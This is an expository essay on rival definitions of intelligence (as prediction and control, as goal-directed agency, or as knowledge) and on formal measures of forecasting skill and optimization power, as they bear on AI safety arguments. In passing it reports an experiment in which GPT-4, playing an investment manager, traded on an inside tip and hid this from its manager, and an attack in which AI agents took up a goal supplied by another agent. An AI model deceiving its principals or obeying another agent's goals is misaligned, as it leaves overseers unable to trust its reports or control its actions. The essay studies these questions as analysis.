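# Intelligence as prediction and control, or as agency: the competing definitions and what they change for AI safety

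## What the dispute is about, and the words it turns on

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mean different things by "intelligence". Some mean the ability to predict an environment and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Others hold that a system without goals is not intelligent, however well it predicts. Still others mean only the ability to acquire and use knowledge. The choice of definition matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In many of the field's arguments, the premise is that machines will become more intelligent than people, and the conclusion is that they will pursue their own goals or take power from humans. Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on what "more intelligent" means.

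Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected seventy-one definitions of intelligence and found that most converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, starts from that definition.

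The formula would make heads of government the most intelligent people alive, because they can raise taxes, close a border, order a vaccination campaign or start a war, and no scientist can achieve such a range of goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls that somebody drew this conclusion from a definition Patel had just offered, and he concedes that he had defined power rather than intelligence.

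### Three views and an objection

On the control view, intelligence is the ability to predict an environment and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both are engines because of the work they do.

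On the agency view, a system that pursues no goals is not intelligent. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". He builds on McCarthy's definition in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

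The cognitive view separates intelligence from agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use "intelligence" to mean acquiring and using knowledge, and treat goals and the means of acting as separate properties that a system may lack. They propose building AI with extensive knowledge but no goals.

Patel's essay makes the power objection, which is that the control view counts wealth, office and other people's cooperation as intelligence. He argues that a president gets things done largely because millions of people accept the government's authority.

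The objection is older than his essay. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, imagines Bill Gates giving its author ten billion dollars, which would let the author achieve far more goals without becoming any more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, so that intelligence becomes efficiency at reaching goals across many domains. This works tolerably for money, which comes in units, but less well for political office. A president's score falls if the obedience of the civil service counts as a resource, and rises if winning that obedience counts as an achievement. McCarthy's phrase "computational part" instead includes the planning of an election campaign, which involves computation, and excludes a treasury, which doesn't. A careful definition can thus avoid equating intelligence with power, but no definition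 settles how much of anyone's power comes from the computational part.

### The basic terms

A *world model* is information inside a system that lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A driver who knows that braking on ice will make the car skid has a world model, at least of cars and ice. *Control*, or steering, means making some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be, across varying conditions. Because it must work across varying conditions, somebody who opens a window once and happens to cool the room has not controlled its temperature. Policy documents often use "control" differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean people monitoring a system and intervening so that it behaves as they want. Here the word refers to what a system does to its surroundings, unless the text speaks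 of human control.

*Goal-directedness* is the tendency to choose actions because they lead to a particular outcome. For example, a commuter who finds the bridge closed takes the tunnel to reach the same destination. Researchers do not yet have a way to determine a machine's goals by examining it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to supply precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief", among other things.

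*Access* is the means a system has for acting on the world, such as tools, accounts and money. Bengio and colleagues call these means "affordances". Their extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no affordances. For software, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" in much the same sense, to mean the tools, permissions and other systems an agent can reach.

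*Agency* is goal-directedness together with the access to act on it, though usage varies considerably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes agency to anything whose behaviour keeps moving outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, including a chess program. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) ties agency to a persistent inner state and objectives from within. It attributes agency to bacteria and the Venus flytrap, and says that agency does not imply intelligence. Many writers conflate agency with *autonomy*, a word better reserved for how far a system acts without asking anyone's approval.

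*Power* is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about from its position, including through resources and other people. It is broader than access because it includes what others will do on the agent's behalf, and it implies nothing about motive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument that AI systems will try to disempower humanity, notes that one leading theorem treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The paper adds that an agent that selflessly wants to help humanity could also seek power in this sense.

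A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. "Heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is a complete policy for a thermostat. A policy need not involve visible planning. One chess program may search through thousands of continuations before it moves, while another, a trained neural network, produces a move at once, but both have policies. *Capability* is measured performance on a stated set of tasks. It implies less than the other terms, since a test score can show that a system finishes a job without showing whether it has a world model or a goal.

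### Six systems compared

The table rates six familiar systems on five of these properties. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| System | World model | Control | Goals | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-forecasting program | Detailed for the atmosphere; nothing about effects of its own | None over the weather | None | Publishes a forecast | Almost none |
| Thermostat | Little or none | Reliable, over one temperature | Depends on the definition | One switch | Almost none |
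| Chess engine | Exact, for chess only | Very strong, on the board | Winning | Legal moves | None outside the game |
| Language model that only answers questions | Broad, but experts dispute whether it is a model of the world | Slight, through what readers do with the answers | Weak or disputed | Text on a screen | Small, and mostly its users' |
| The same model with tools | The same, plus fresh observations | Greater: it can act, check and correct | Usually a task in its instructions | Files, web, accounts, whatever its operator grants | Varies with permissions |
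| Head of government | Human, with gaps that advisers partly fill | Wide but contested | Many | Office, budget, staff, armed forces | Very great |

The forecasting program contains a great deal of information about the atmosphere but doesn't affect the weather, while the thermostat contains almost no information but keeps a room at 20 degrees. Whether the thermostat has a goal is less clear. *Rich Sutton*, by Matuschak, summarises a 2016 piece in which Sutton discussed this example. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton proposed that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. By that test, a tenant and a heating engineer may reach different answers about the thermostat. The test is sensible for everyday speech but awkward for a view that makes goals the essence of intelligence, because whether a system is intelligent would then depend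 partly on who is observing it.

A chess engine has a world model, strong control and a definite aim, but no power outside its game. Yudkowsky and Soares use the engine Stockfish as their example of steering in a narrow domain. It is harmless because it models only chess and can only make chess moves, and playing better would not change that.

The two language-model rows describe one trained network with the same stored knowledge but different software around it. With tools, the model takes an action, observes the result and acts again. The rows usually differ in more than access to tools, because an operator who connects the tools normally also writes a task into the instructions, and that task works as a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but that later tuning usually makes it so, and that suitable software can put even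 the untuned model to goal-directed use. The goal need not come from a person. *Math for AI safety* cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that another AI agent had supplied.

A system with little access can still be important. Windows on Theory's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* compares a question-answering model with a forklift, which lets an ordinary driver lift more than a champion strongwoman. The driver and machine have that strength together, and a model with no aims of its own can likewise add to the power of whoever consults it. For similar reasons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions when analysing how an AI acting by itself could cause a catastrophe. It also notes that people can do severe harm with systems that have little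 autonomy.

A head of government who loses an election has the same knowledge, skill and ambitions the next morning, but most of the power goes to someone else. This shows that power at a given moment is not a property of a mind. It leaves open whether the more intelligent candidate tends to win.

### What is verbal and what is factual

*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* uses an old puzzle to distinguish disagreements about words from disagreements about the world. A tree falls in a forest where nobody hears it. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't, but by "sound" Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means an experience in a listener. Once each explains what he means, they have nothing left to disagree about. The chapter recommends doing the same with "intelligence" by banning the word for a while and naming the intended property instead.

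Much of the dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence". On the cognitive view, a forecasting program has some intelligence in a narrow field. On the agency view it has none, and on the control view it has only one of the two required abilities, because it predicts but doesn't control. People who hold these three views can still agree about every cell in the program's row of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to other definitions in other contexts. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they use the word for what a system can do, whatever process inside produces it.

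A definition can still mislead if it hides a factual claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of putting understanding and acting under one word, which makes every sufficiently intelligent system an agent by definition. Its example is Google Maps, which predicts how long a commute will take but cannot clear the traffic. This is a fair objection to the definition. If steering is part of the meaning of "intelligent", then "more intelligent systems steer better" is true by definition and gives no reason to expect that a better forecaster will start to steer. But the book does not rest on the definition alone. Separate chapters argue that very capable machines would pursue ends, and that those ends would not be the ones people intended, and the truth of those claims does not depend on how "intelligence" is defined.

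Newer definitions build in similar links. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to use internal structure, within limited resources, for better "prediction, control, and robustness", so one word covers questions from three columns. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews the proposal that intelligence is simply the ability to predict. Supporters like this proposal because prediction explains how an agent reaches its goals. The agent predicts what each action would cause and picks the best one. This is a plausible account of how some agents work, but it does not show that every good predictor is an agent.

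### The questions that evidence has to answer

Once the meaning of "intelligence" is settled, four factual questions remain, each about whether having one property in the table leads to having another.

A thermostat seems to control temperature without a world model, but it has only one variable to track and one switch. A system that steers well through many unfamiliar situations may need information about how those situations work. If so, people who inspect such a system can expect to find knowledge inside it, and perhaps learn to read it.

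One point of dispute is whether prediction leads to agency. Yudkowsky and Soares think that excellent prediction requires planning, because it involves designing experiments and deciding what to think about next. The review in Reason argues that a system that cannot run experiments will just predict less well. Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that only predicts and explains, so they need prediction not to lead to agency, at least if the designers take care.

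A deposed president loses power in a day without becoming less intelligent, so intelligence doesn't always bring power. But this example doesn't show how often intelligence fails to bring power over a lifetime, or in comparisons between nations or between humans and chimpanzees. It also isn't obvious that the human pattern would hold for machines that can run as thousands of cooperating copies.

It is hard to tell from the usual measurements whether goal pursuit grows with capability. *Math for AI safety* reports that the time horizon, the length of software task that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. It adds that the measure tracks behaviour but doesn't define a goal. A system might finish longer tasks because it knows more and makes fewer mistakes, or because it pursues a goal more persistently when it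 meets obstacles. In the second case, developers trying only to make a more useful product would also be making the system more persistent in pursuing its goals.

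## Does intelligence require goals? What experts say and what philosophers argue

Experts on human intelligence mostly leave goals out when they list what intelligence consists of. AI researchers mention goals far more often, and some of them hold the agency view.

### What experts count as part of intelligence

Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987) reports the best-known survey, conducted in 1984. They sent a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators, and 661 completed it, about two-thirds of whom had published on intelligence or testing. One question asked which of thirteen abilities and traits were important elements of intelligence. Almost everyone who answered chose abstract thinking or reasoning (99.3%), problem solving (97.7%) and the capacity to acquire knowledge (96%), and 77.2% chose adaptation to one's environment.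 Only 24% chose goal-directedness, about as many as chose sharp senses, and 18.9% chose achievement motivation.

Snyderman and Rothman asked the respondents to rate how much various personal characteristics affect a test score, from 1 (little importance) to 4 (very important). The average rating was 2.96 for persistence and 2.87 for achievement motivation. So most of these experts thought that wanting to do well raises the score, but few counted it as part of what the test is meant to measure. The British psychologist Cyril Burt had taken the same position decades earlier, writing that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry".

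The 24% figure is weaker evidence against the agency view than it looks, because everyone who takes an intelligence test has goals. Experts could consider goals necessary for intelligence and still not list them, just as few athletics coaches would list a heartbeat among the things that make a good sprinter. Most of the experts evidently did not think that being more goal-directed makes a person more intelligent, but nobody asked them whether something without goals could be intelligent.

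Rindermann, Coyle and Becker repeated the survey in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*. They invited 1,237 people, of whom 228 took part and only 70 finished. Understanding, logic and problem solving ranked near the top, and achievement motivation was in the lowest group. The list on their slides has no item for goal-directedness, so it doesn't help show whether experts think intelligence requires goals.

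AI researchers mention goals in their definitions of intelligence more often than psychologists do. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists seventy-one definitions. Ten of the eighteen from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with about five of the thirty-five from psychologists and none of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies. The two professions probably differ because psychologists compare people, who all have goals already, whereas AI researchers have to specify what a machine should achieve before anyone can judge how well it does.

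Goals are central to Legg and Hutter's definition, although only about fifteen of the definitions they collected mention them. They defend this by arguing that many definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing in different words. Their argument has some merit, because solving a problem means succeeding at something, and it's hard to describe success without mentioning an aim. But the aim may belong to whoever set the problem rather than to the solver.

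Monett and Lewis's *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports preliminary results from a survey about definitions of human and machine intelligence. Among the definitions of machine intelligence, respondents gave the highest rating to computer scientist Pei Wang's, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition doesn't mention goals, though a supporter of the agency view could ask what the system is adapting for. The survey sought opinions from professionals of many kinds, so its results don't represent AI researchers specifically. Monett and Lewis also recruited at least some respondents by open invitation, as CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* shows, and people who answer an open invitation may differ from those who ignore it.

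### What a survey of usage can settle

People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists later adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because it was more useful to them. A careful survey of sailors before that change would have shown what "fish" meant, but not whether whales breathe air.

The example comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* applies it to this dispute. Carnap thought a definition of this kind could be more or less satisfactory, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was right or wrong. He proposed four tests: similarity to existing usage, exactness, usefulness in science, and simplicity. A survey is evidence only about the first. Snyderman and Rothman made a similar point about their own results, writing that "issues of fact are not settled via consensus".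 Some 53% of their respondents thought psychologists and educators had reached a consensus about which behaviours count as intelligent, and 39.5% thought they had not.

The surveys do indicate that most experts on human intelligence don't use "intelligence" the way supporters of the agency view do. Those supporters therefore need to show that the change in meaning is worth making, as the zoologists did with "fish".

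### Sutton's case for requiring goals

McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. Sutton bases a theory of learning on McCarthy's definition. A learner needs some standard for judging whether one action turns out better than another. A chess program can use wins and losses as that standard, and over many thousands of games it can learn which moves tend to lead to defeat. Reinforcement learning expresses the standard as a number, the reward, which the program tries to maximise. In a conversation on AIhub, a website about AI research, Sutton said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

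Sutton thinks language models lack such a standard. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next piece of a text that a person wrote. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he argued that without a goal "there's no right thing to say", and so nothing to check an answer against. Patel, the interviewer, suggested that predicting the next word is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a system that only predicts text doesn't influence what comes next. For example, a model trained this way learns how to treat a burn from what people write about burns, without any feedback on whether anyone's burn healed.

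This argument works well for learning what to do but less well for learning what is true. If a weather-forecasting program predicts rain and the next day is dry, its makers can use the error to improve it. The program's standard of success is accuracy, and it needs no aim for the weather. The same holds for a program that predicts the next word of a text, since its prediction can be checked against the actual word. So learning about the world does not require a goal of changing it. Anyone who counts such learning as intelligence, as Bengio and colleagues do, can accept everything Sutton says about action and still reject his definition.

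His description also fits only part of how developers now train language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention work in which researchers trained a language model further on its own successful chains of reasoning. In that kind of training there is a right thing to say, at least for problems with checkable answers.

Sutton does not always treat the matter as all or nothing. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. If having a goal were the essence of intelligence and language models had none, the fraction should be zero. Sutton also has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. This doesn't count against his argument, but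 it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

### When a system has a goal

Sutton's test for whether a system has a goal rests on Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what something will do. You can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, or you can ignore the physics and assume that it will work as its designer intended. An ordinary player facing a chess computer can't practically use either method and does better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a reader's summary of a 2020 paper by Sutton, gives the test in full: a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

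As the thermostat showed, whether a system has a goal seems to depend on who is looking. Dennett's defence was that the patterns are real even though an observer has to adopt the intentional stance to see them. Two observers can compare how much the stance helps them predict what a system will do. Assuming that a stone wants to lie still predicts its behaviour no better than assuming that it is heavy. Assuming that a chess engine wants to win lets a beginner predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its program. The thermostat falls in between, because the assumption works but saves very little effort. On this reading, having a goal is a matter of degree, and observers who know the same facts should roughly agree about the degree.

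Sutton's test is hard to reconcile with what he says about language models. A programmer might give a model some faulty software and ask it to make the tests pass. The model edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another edit. The programmer can predict much of this by assuming that the model is trying to make the tests pass, and almost nothing by studying the billions of numbers inside the network. The system therefore has a goal by Sutton's test. He could answer that the goal is the programmer's and that the model is only carrying it out. That may be true, but the test provides no way to tell whose goal it is.

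### Goals of one's own

Johannes Jaeger and co-authors argue that only organisms have goals of their own, because only organisms maintain themselves. A bacterium falls apart unless it keeps taking in food and repairing its membrane, so food is good for it whether or not anyone is observing it. A chess engine that loses every game stays on the disk unchanged. Winning matters to the people who wrote the engine and the people who play with it.

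Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, start from similar biology but reach a milder conclusion. They describe active inference, a theory on which organisms have objective goals, such as staying alive and reproducing, and meet them by keeping their internal conditions steady. They see intelligent behaviour as adaptive control that comes from accurate prediction, which is close to the control view. On their account, an artificial system can also count as well adapted if it is likely to persist and to copy itself or pass on information. They criticise language models for being poor at transferring what they have learned to particular new situations, a fault that engineers might correct.

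Jaeger explains well why an organism has something at stake and a chess engine does not, but it is less clear why intelligence should require a stake. Two identical computers could solve the same unfamiliar problem by the same steps, one in a laboratory and the other as part of an imaginary robot that has to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts. If intelligence requires goals of one's own in Jaeger's sense, only the second computer can be intelligent, even though both did the same thing. That distinction doesn't help explain how the problem was solved, but it might help a great deal in working out whether a machine has reasons of its own to resist being switched off.

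Computer scientists are divided on the same point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list seven influential definitions of an AI agent. In Franklin and Graesser's, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". In Wooldridge's, agents act "to meet their design objectives". A robot vacuum cleaner satisfies Wooldridge's definition, but whether it satisfies Franklin and Graesser's depends on what counts as having an agenda of its own.

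A goal can be an agent's own even if something else supplied it. Natural selection gave people hunger, and parents and teachers gave them many of their ambitions, yet we still call these goals their own. One could require that the agent approve of the goal on reflection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a group of philosophers, Harry Frankfurt among them, who distinguish a dog that eats when hungry from a person who asks why she eats under stress and decides to stop. But this requirement would exclude dogs, which can solve problems, and so make goals of one's own much rarer than intelligence. A more workable criterion is whether the goal persists after the instruction is withdrawn. An assistant program that is booking a flight will normally stop when its user cancels the trip, whereas a hungry person stays hungry even if asked not to be.

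*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, applies the distinction to language models. He compares a model with a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but whoever wrote the script planned the deception. He discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulation. The model received an inside tip, traded on it and hid the reason from its fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov replies that the experimenters had supplied both the role and the objective. He adds that changing the instructions made the model much more or less likely to make the illegal trade.

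That last point is weak, because human traders also break rules more often when their employers encourage it. Shkolnikov's stronger point is that the experiment does not show where the objective came from. He also accepts that a deception can do harm whatever the source of its objective, and gives the example of old poker-playing computers that took gamblers' money.

### Plants, bacteria and a bored child

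The agency view thus has two versions. In the weaker version, an intelligent system must have some goal, which somebody else may have assigned. In the stronger version, the goal must be the system's own. Sutton's account of reward fits the weaker version, since the designer of a reinforcement-learning system normally chooses the reward. Jaeger's argument supports the stronger version. The usual counterexamples affect the two versions differently.

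A Venus flytrap closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession, and a bacterium swims towards sugar. On Jaeger's account, the ends they serve are as much their own as any, yet hardly anybody would call either of them intelligent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* used bacteria to argue that Sutton had confused intelligence with life. The example refutes the claim that goals are enough for intelligence, which Sutton sometimes makes. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* quotes him saying that "something is intelligent if it can achieve goals". The example doesn't refute either version of the agency view, because both claim only that goals are necessary. Even Sutton's looser statement can be defended, because McCarthy allowed for degrees of intelligence and spoke only of the computational part of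 achieving goals. A flytrap computes little more than a count of touches, so it would have very little intelligence rather than none.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". He argues that AI systems complete tasks successfully without understanding them. By "agency" he means roughly that a system interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction and adapts, which doesn't require goals of its own. His position conflicts with McCarthy's definition, under which a machine that reliably achieves assigned goals by computing has some intelligence. Floridi and McCarthy could agree on what a machine does and disagree only about whether "intelligence" should imply understanding. Bengio and colleagues want machines with intelligence and no agency, but they and Floridi mean different things by both words, so their position isn't simply the reverse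 of his.

The unwilling child is meant as the opposite case, intelligence without the goal. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a standard reasoning test in which each puzzle shows a pattern of shapes with one piece missing. Suppose a girl works through the test because an adult has put it in front of her. She has no interest in the puzzles and no wish to do well, but she gets nearly all of them right, and most people would call her intelligent.

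The example is no problem for the weaker version, because the tester assigned a goal and the girl took it on, if only to get out of the room. Another comment on the LessWrong post argues more generally that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the agent's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". The example seems to be a more serious objection to the stronger version, because the girl doesn't care about the puzzles. But she does care about lunch, her friends and going home, so her case shows only that an intelligent being can do a task well without wanting to, not that a being that wants nothing could be intelligent.

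A child who refuses to take a test is a harder case for definitions that measure achievement, because she scores zero but may be the cleverest in the class. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals. Her intelligence then depends on how well she could do if she tried, and a blank sheet only makes it hard to measure. The definition requires the ability to complete goals but not the desire to, so it gives some support to the weaker version and none to the stronger. The word "novel" matters for machines, because a system may do well on a task by having met many similar ones. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence pointed more towards artificial achievement and expertise than towards artificial intelligence, but that judgement is now two years old and depends on results that have since changed a great deal.

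### The case of the language model

To refute the agency view, a critic needs a system that solves unfamiliar problems and has no goals. The nearest candidate is a language model that only answers questions. A defender of the weaker version can reply that being asked a question gives the model a goal, which is to answer it. This reply saves the definition, but the goal requirement then excludes very little, because almost anything that can solve problems would have a goal whenever somebody gave it a problem. Even the goal-free question-answerers that Bengio and colleagues propose would meet the requirement.

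The other reply is that the intelligence belongs to the millions of people who wrote the model's training text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and co-authors regard language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. A library can contain excellent advice on treating burns without being intelligent. If a language model is similar, its good answers show the intelligence of those writers, and we don't need to credit the model with any.

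Gopnik's view explains how a model can be useful without wanting anything, and it fits Sutton's description of language models as imitators of people. It is also testable, because if models only pass on what people already know, they should do much worse on problems whose solutions nobody has written down. The comparison with a library is weaker for models with tools, since a library can't run a program, detect that it has failed and rewrite it. Gopnik's supporters could say that the model learned to do this from people, but human programmers also learned it from other people.

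If the agency view requires only an assigned goal, the model that repairs software is intelligent to some degree, but that is no reason to think it will pursue anything once the tests pass. If the view requires the goal to be the model's own, high test scores cannot establish that the model is intelligent, because someone would first have to show that it has a goal when nobody has given it a task.

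## Formal measures of prediction, control, goal achievement and power

Computer scientists have written formulas for power and for several of the abilities that people call intelligence. The formulas assign scores to different things, such as a forecast, an outcome, a policy or a position in the world. One way to compare them, borrowed from the power objection, is to ask whether a person's score would rise if they received a fortune or a high office but were otherwise unchanged.

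### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what actually happened, they can raise it by exaggerating. Under this rule, someone who gave rain 80% gets 0.8 points if it rains. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives an example in which it rains on 80% of days and no clue distinguishes the wet days from the dry ones. A forecaster who honestly gives rain 80% every day gets 0.8 points on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, an average of 0.68. (The supplement's figure is 0.64, which leaves out the dry days.) A forecaster who claims to be certain of rain every day averages 0.8.

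The logarithmic score removes the incentive. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened:

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less.

| Forecast of rain | Average under the simple rule | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
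| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The forecaster who gives 90% scores slightly better than the honest one on wet days (−0.15 against −0.32) but much worse on dry days (−3.32 against −2.32), and so scores lower on average. The forecaster who gives 100% assigns dry weather zero probability, so the first dry day brings an infinite penalty.

Some other scoring rules, such as the squared error that meteorologists use, also give forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. The logarithmic rule has the added advantage that the total score doesn't depend on how the questions are divided. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky 80%, and dry ground 50% if the sky is blue. That implies a 40% chance of both. The logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5, so a single question about the combination produces the same score as the two separate questions.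 Developers use the logarithmic rule when they train language models to predict text.

The logarithmic score isolates predictive ability only for events that the forecaster can't affect. Money isn't part of the formula, and a weather forecaster who buys satellites scores better only by learning more about the weather. But a finance minister who forecasts a tax rise and then announces one also gets an excellent score, because the formula doesn't distinguish foresight from influence.

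### The free choice in steering

Yudkowsky and Soares use this score to contrast prediction with steering. Two forecasters with the same information tend to agree more as they improve, because both are trying to match the same reality, whereas equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may still want opposite results.

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, provides the mathematics behind this contrast. In this theory an agent rates each action by a weighted average:

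expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

The utility of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent values it. Suppose a farmer and a bride both think there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and that seeding the clouds would raise it to 90%. The farmer values rain at 1 and a dry day at 0, so seeding would raise his expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9. The bride's values are the reverse, so seeding would lower hers from 0.2 to 0.1. Their forecasts are identical and will earn the same score, but they make opposite choices.

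John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as though it had a utility function if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A small enough change in the odds doesn't reverse a strict preference, and neither does mixing the same third gamble into both options. These conditions don't restrict which outcomes the agent likes, so agents with different goals can satisfy all four. The original theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a version that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's choices.

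Under the theorem, then, consistency doesn't determine an agent's goal, though the people who build a machine may still manage to. The theorem also doesn't show that every capable machine has a goal, since it starts from an agent that already prefers some outcomes to others. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a practical lesson that holds despite these limits. More data and computing power may well correct an AI's bad forecasts, but if the AI is steering towards the wrong outcome, the extra resources may only make it better at getting there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some steering skills are useful whatever the goal, just as driving lessons are useful whatever the destination.

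To judge how well an agent steers, then, one has to know or guess what it is trying to achieve.

### Optimization power

In *Optimization*, a blog post from September 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure control once the agent's preferences are known. List the possible outcomes and rank them by those preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got, and divide by the total number. The logarithm turns this fraction into bits:

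optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

A robot's goal might be to have as many of ten light switches on as possible. The switches have 1,024 possible settings. If the robot turns them all on, it has reached the best of the 1,024 and scores 10 bits. If it leaves one off, eleven settings are at least as good as the result (the ten with nine switches on, and the one with all ten on), so it scores about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of settings that are at least as good as the result, and 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

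Simple counting treats all the settings as equally likely without the robot. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default probability, the chance that things would have turned out at least as well if the agent had done nothing. If each switch is normally on nine times out of ten, all ten will be on by default about 35% of the time, and the robot's achievement scores only 1.5 bits. Choosing the right default is often the hardest part. One commenter on the post notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score can depend mostly on where they are.

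A score based on a single outcome cannot separate skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery with odds of one in fourteen million scores nearly 24 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also defines a version that averages the score over all the outcomes an action might lead to, which largely solves this problem. The baseline for this average is still above zero, because an agent that acts at random averages about 1.4 bits when there are very many outcomes and no ties.

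The number also reflects how rare a result is, not how hard it is to achieve. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's longer post on the subject, a reader called Toby compared two tasks: writing ten million binary digits that are all the same, and writing ten million that form a music file that sounds nice. Only two strings meet the first requirement, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make pleasant music, so the second task is worth fewer bits, although a beginner could program the first and the second requires a composer. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately think of a short program for it, and that a mind trying strings blindly would find it harder. This is true, but it confirms that the number doesn't measure how much work a particular mind has to do to hit the target.

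Another comment describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to make sure the coin is gone. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will leave the rest of the world alone.

One of the first comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that wealth and power, as well as intelligence, help people achieve unlikely goals and so raise their optimization power. This was an early version of Patel's objection. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division made little sense and recommended a production function, which describes how output depends on each of several inputs.

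In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller, so a blind search would need about a trillion times as many attempts to hit it. Hitting it with only twice as many operations looks like a remarkable improvement.

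Dividing by resources is also hard to apply to a case from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. A village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. If the money counts as a resource, his score comes back down, but the money was already there and he gained the use of it by learning something.

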